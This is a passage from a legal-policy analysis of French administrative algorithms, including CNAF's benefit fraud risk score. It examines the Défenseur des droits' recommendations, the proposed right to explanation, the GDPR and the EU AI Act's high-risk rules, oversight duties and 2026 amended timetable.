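Over-representation alone doesn't show that the difference in treatment is unjustified, because some groups may receive more overpayments, for instance if their incomes change often. CNAF would still have to show that the difference is necessary and appropriate. In its April 2026 report, the Défenseur des droits accepts that checks are legitimate in principle, but calls social security bodies' justifications for such differences approximate and their evaluation of the effects on recipients deficient.

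CNAF's results don't resolve this criticism because they don't isolate what the score contributed. CNAF reported 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million in detected fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but these totals cover every kind of check.

La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### What has become of the recommendations

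In 2024, the Défenseur des droits asked the government to penalise bodies that don't publish their rules and to survey compliance nationwide. There was still no penalty in March 2026, when Pénicaud testified to the Assemblée nationale, and there is no sign of a survey. A penalty without a survey would probably fall only on the bodies that activists happened to examine.

A penalty would also need someone to impose it. Pénicaud suggested giving Cada more resources and powers. The 2024 report mentions, but does not adopt, proposals to make Cada's opinions binding.

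The institution also recommended support for citizen watchdogs. ODAP told the inquiry that it had no funding and that no administration had ever contacted it directly.

The Défenseur des droits also recommended that the government write templates for information requests and display them on agencies' websites. Associations have done some of this themselves. In 2026, Changer de Cap, the Fondation pour le Logement and Amnesty International France's foundation were running Espace de droits, a website with tools for requesting explanations and lodging appeals. People who receive an agency's letter have to find the site on their own.

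It is unclear whether the government has acted on the remaining proposals. The Défenseur des droits wanted the government to consider simplifying the overlap between the CRPA and data protection law without reducing anyone's rights, and wanted agencies to train staff to recognise information requests. It also asked for Etalab's guide to public algorithms, which already has a model explicit statement, to include sample replies to users, examples of published rules and material for local authorities.

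## The proposed right to explanation and the EU AI Act

An agency can send someone all four items the CRPA requires without showing that its decision was right. The Défenseur des droits therefore recommends a "right to explanation" for every individual administrative decision that an algorithm makes or helps make. The EU AI Act also creates a right to explanation, but only for decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems.

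### Information, explanation and justification

Drawing on the work of computer scientists Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer, the Défenseur des droits distinguishes three things an agency can give a user. *Information* makes something visible, such as the fact that the agency used an algorithm. An *explanation* makes a result understandable, either by accounting for one person's case or by describing the system's general logic. A *justification* gives reasons to accept the result, based on something outside the system, such as a statute or a policy objective.

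Hénin and Le Métayer use a refused loan to show the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. A bank explains the refusal if it tells the applicant that their debt exceeds one third of their income. It justifies the refusal if it adds that the law forbids loans that push debt above that level. The applicant can use the explanation to check the figures and perhaps show that their debt is only 30% of their income. The justification lets them check the law, which may contain an exception.

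The four CRPA items mostly explain a decision rather than justify it. In the heating grant example, they showed Nadia that the program had counted one child, but she had to check the city's website to learn that the rules counted children up to 20. French law already requires some justification, since Article L. 211-5 of the CRPA separately requires agencies to state the legal and factual reasons for certain decisions. But a general reference to the grant's rules wouldn't show whether the program had applied them correctly.

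Most people could not understand a decision about them from the source code alone, because the code covers every case the program might meet and they would have to trace their own data through it. In a 2023 survey that the Défenseur des droits cites, only 24% of respondents said they knew exactly what AI means. Some errors are also in the data rather than the code, as in the Affelnet case, where the program may have processed the pupil's zero exactly as its programmers intended.

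### Tools for explaining a decision

*Catala*, a project of the French research institute Inria, links a program's source code to the legal texts it implements. A lawyer could read the code for Nadia's grant beside the rule on children's ages and notice that one used 18 and the other 20. The Défenseur des droits also wants agencies to assess whether they could use this method to generate detailed personal explanations automatically. The method suits taxes and benefits, where legal texts set the rules, but it would be less useful for CNAF's risk score, because no legal text sets its coefficients.

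Hénin and Le Métayer developed *Algocate*, a tool that automates justifications. For the refused loan, such a tool would have to report the applicant's debt and also connect the refusal to the one-third rule. The Défenseur des droits notes that most existing methods give an explanation in a fixed form, such as a list of the main factors, and don't let the person ask follow-up questions.

A *simulator* lets users change inputs, such as their age or family income, and see how the result changes. If Nadia changed her older child's age from 19 to 17, the simulated grant would rise from €55 to €70, and she would have evidence of the faulty age limit without reading any code. Anyone with the skills could already build a simulator for CNAF's score from the published code.

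### Can a learning system meet the CRPA's requirements?

The Défenseur des droits argues that the CRPA may rule out some learning systems even where an official takes part in the decision:

1. On request, an agency must give a person the parameters of the processing and, where applicable, their weights, as it applied them to that person's situation.
2. It may be impossible to determine the exact weights in a model that a computer has learned from data.
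3. An agency that uses such a model, even for part of a decision, may therefore be unable to comply.

The first premise is correct, but an agency could argue that a system with no fixed weight for each factor has no "applicable" weights to disclose. The agency would still have to describe the operations in an intelligible form. A neural network has exact parameters, and the CNIL's definition of "parameter" includes the weight of each neuron, so the difficulty is making the parameters intelligible rather than stating them precisely.

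The second premise is false for simple learned models. The weights in CNAF's logistic regression are exact, and CNAF could set out a household's calculation on one page. For example, if a household otherwise had a 10% risk (odds of about 0.11), applying the odds ratios for high benefits (2.9) and for an income of twice the minimum wage (0.4) would raise its odds to about 0.13, a risk of about 11%.

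The premise is stronger for complex models, because the available methods are approximate and a factor may have no single true weight. Suppose a model adds 20 points to a risk score only if a household has both moved recently and lost income. Removing either factor removes all 20 points, so each seems to be worth 20, yet together they are also worth 20. The model therefore contains no single true weight for either factor. A common family of methods based on Shapley values, from game theory, would assign 10 points to each, but this is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and other conventions would give different answers.

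An agency can explain a decision without disclosing weights by telling the person which change in their data would have changed the result. It can check this explanation by rerunning the model with that change, however complex the model is. But this alone probably wouldn't satisfy the CRPA, because the decree lists parameters and weights.

The argument therefore counts against opaque models, not against machine learning in general. If the government follows the recommendation to determine which systems agencies may use for partially automated decisions, it could require that an agency be able to reproduce a named person's result and identify the facts that produced it. This rule would last longer than a list of permitted techniques, which would quickly become outdated. CNAF's regression could meet it, but a large language model that assessed a claimant's file probably couldn't, because the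 reasons it gives may not match what produced its answer.

### What a right to explanation would add

In February 2025, three months after the Défenseur des droits published its report, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, although the assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

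The Court held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, as a simulator does, might be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

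Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The GDPR already covers fully automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most for partially automated ones.

| | CRPA's four items | GDPR after C-203/22 | Article 86 of the AI Act | Proposed right |
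|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Partially or fully automated administrative decisions | Solely automated decisions about individuals, public or private | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Partially or fully automated administrative decisions |
| Systems | Any algorithm | Any that processes personal data | Listed high-risk AI systems | Any algorithm |
| Content | Algorithm's contribution, data and sources, parameters and any weights, operations | Procedure and principles actually applied | AI system's role and main elements of the decision | Not defined |
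| Secrets | Agency may withhold what the CRPA protects | Authority or court weighs trade secrets case by case | EU or national law may make exceptions | Not defined |

The proposed right would cover the same range of decisions as the CRPA, so its value would depend on what an explanation must contain and how the right is enforced. The Défenseur des droits leaves both open. Parliament could require agencies to cite the rule behind each step, which is not among the four items. It could also give someone the power to penalise agencies that don't answer. Without a penalty, the new right could be as widely ignored as the duty to publish rules. Parliament would also have to decide whether the right overrides the special exemption for Parcoursup's admissions boards.

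The law has moved closer to the proposal, as the Court has strengthened explanations for fully automated decisions and Article 86 extends them to some partially automated ones. A French claimant still has only the CRPA when an official takes a real part in a decision and the system is not high-risk AI. The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, and *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note by the law firm White & Case, describes them as still under negotiation in summer 2026.

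### Which public systems the AI Act covers

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. It covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In education, it covers AI used to admit students or assign them places, assess learning, assess the level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in exams.

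Article 6(3) lets a system in one of these fields escape the high-risk category if it does any one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

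These exemptions do not apply to a system that *profiles* people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The Défenseur des droits worries that public bodies' systems could still leave the high-risk category through these exemptions and lose its safeguards.

A benefit risk score such as CNAF's evaluates named people, so it is profiling and doesn't qualify for the "preparatory task" exemption. But CNAF could argue that Annex III doesn't cover the score, because it selects files for checks and doesn't grant or reclaim benefits. CNAF might also argue that a simple regression isn't AI. Software estimated the regression's weights from past data, which suggests the inference that the Act's definition requires, but the trained model only applies a fixed formula.

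A tool that recognises payslips and leases and files them in the right folder probably performs a narrow procedural task, which can exempt it from the AI Act's high-risk classification. If the agency adds a function that marks claimants as unreliable, the tool becomes a profiling system and the exemption no longer applies.

A fixed points scale like Affelnet's is probably outside the Act, although assigning school places is on the high-risk list. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. However, a list of AI technologies that the EU added in 2026 includes expert systems and "symbolic AI", so a program that draws conclusions from encoded knowledge might qualify even if people wrote its rules. A program that only adds up points probably would not, but the CRPA applies to both.

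The Défenseur des droits is right to watch the exemption in Article 6(3), but the profiling exception makes it unavailable for most systems that evaluate individuals. The definition of AI and the wording of Annex III may exclude more of the report's systems from Article 86 than Article 6(3) does. Affelnet caused the clearest harm to a user in the report, and Article 86 would probably not have given the pupil a right to an explanation.

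The provider of a system decides first whether an exemption applies. An agency that builds its own system is the provider, so it makes this decision about its own system. The provider must document its assessment, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the database entry by removing, among other things, the provider's summary of its grounds for the exemption. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to challenge a doubtful exemption.

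### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people whom an agency assigns to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot faults;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output in a particular case;
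- stop the system.

If the Act covers CNAF's score, Article 14's human oversight requirement could force CNAF to change its practice. CNAF has argued that inspectors don't see the scores, which may keep them from anchoring on a number. But inspectors can't interpret a score they can't see, so CNAF would have to assign oversight to someone who can. Article 14 would not apply to the sorting tool if it fell under an exemption, or to a points scale that didn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

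Even where Article 14 of the AI Act applies, it doesn't require a person to examine every file. An agency could give trained staff a clear interface and an override button, and they could still approve each result in seconds. Article 14 therefore can't replace the criteria for human intervention that the Défenseur des droits recommends.

Technical standards will fill in the detail, and a system that meets them will be presumed to comply with the Act. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC was still working on them when the Défenseur des droits published its report. In July 2026 the European Union cited their delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an undated note from the law firm Cobalt, describes the standards as still in development. It is unclear whether the committee has since finished the one on human oversight.

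The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems are also late. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline, according to a Euractiv report summarised in FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions wrote that the guidelines were under public consultation after negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Omnibus in May. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

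### The dates now in force

The Défenseur des droits wrote that all the rules on the high-risk systems in Annex III would apply in 2030. This was wrong even in 2024, when the general date for those rules was 2 August 2026. The year 2030 is the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the final regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original date. It set this timetable:

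- **2 December 2027:** the main high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems.
- **2 August 2028:** they apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** providers and public authorities must bring older high-risk systems into line.

A system counts as older if someone lawfully put it on the market or into service before the rules began to apply. The grace period ends if its design later changes significantly. For example, an agency that starts using a benefits model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply if it doesn't significantly change the design, but an agency that launches a new model in January 2028 must comply at once. The grace period also covers later copies of the same model, so a city could buy one in 2029 and still have until August 2030. This gives agencies a reason to deploy systems early and then avoid improving them.

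The timetable also affects the right to explanation in Article 86. The Omnibus did not amend this article, and the law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that provisions the Omnibus doesn't address keep their dates. Article 86 should therefore have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right yet. For systems that agencies already use and don't significantly change, people may have to wait until August 2030.

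### Access to evidence under Article 77

Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights can access the documentation the Act requires. The Défenseur des droits appears to be one of these bodies, at least in its work on discrimination. Since the 2026 amendments, they send their requests to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority must grant access without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or the agency. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone's rights have been breached, the rights body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

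This could help the Défenseur des droits most when a private supplier holds the documents, or when a complaint depends on how a model treats thousands of people. The amendments also allow providers and agencies to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. An agency could use this provision to check whether a score disadvantages disabled people, but the provision doesn't require this.

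Much of the documentation won't be required until the high-risk rules apply, which for older public systems may be 2030. In the meantime, the Défenseur des droits can use its powers under the 2011 organic law to question agencies directly. The European Union expressly preserved such national powers in the 2026 amendments. These powers also cover points tables and other systems outside the AI Act.
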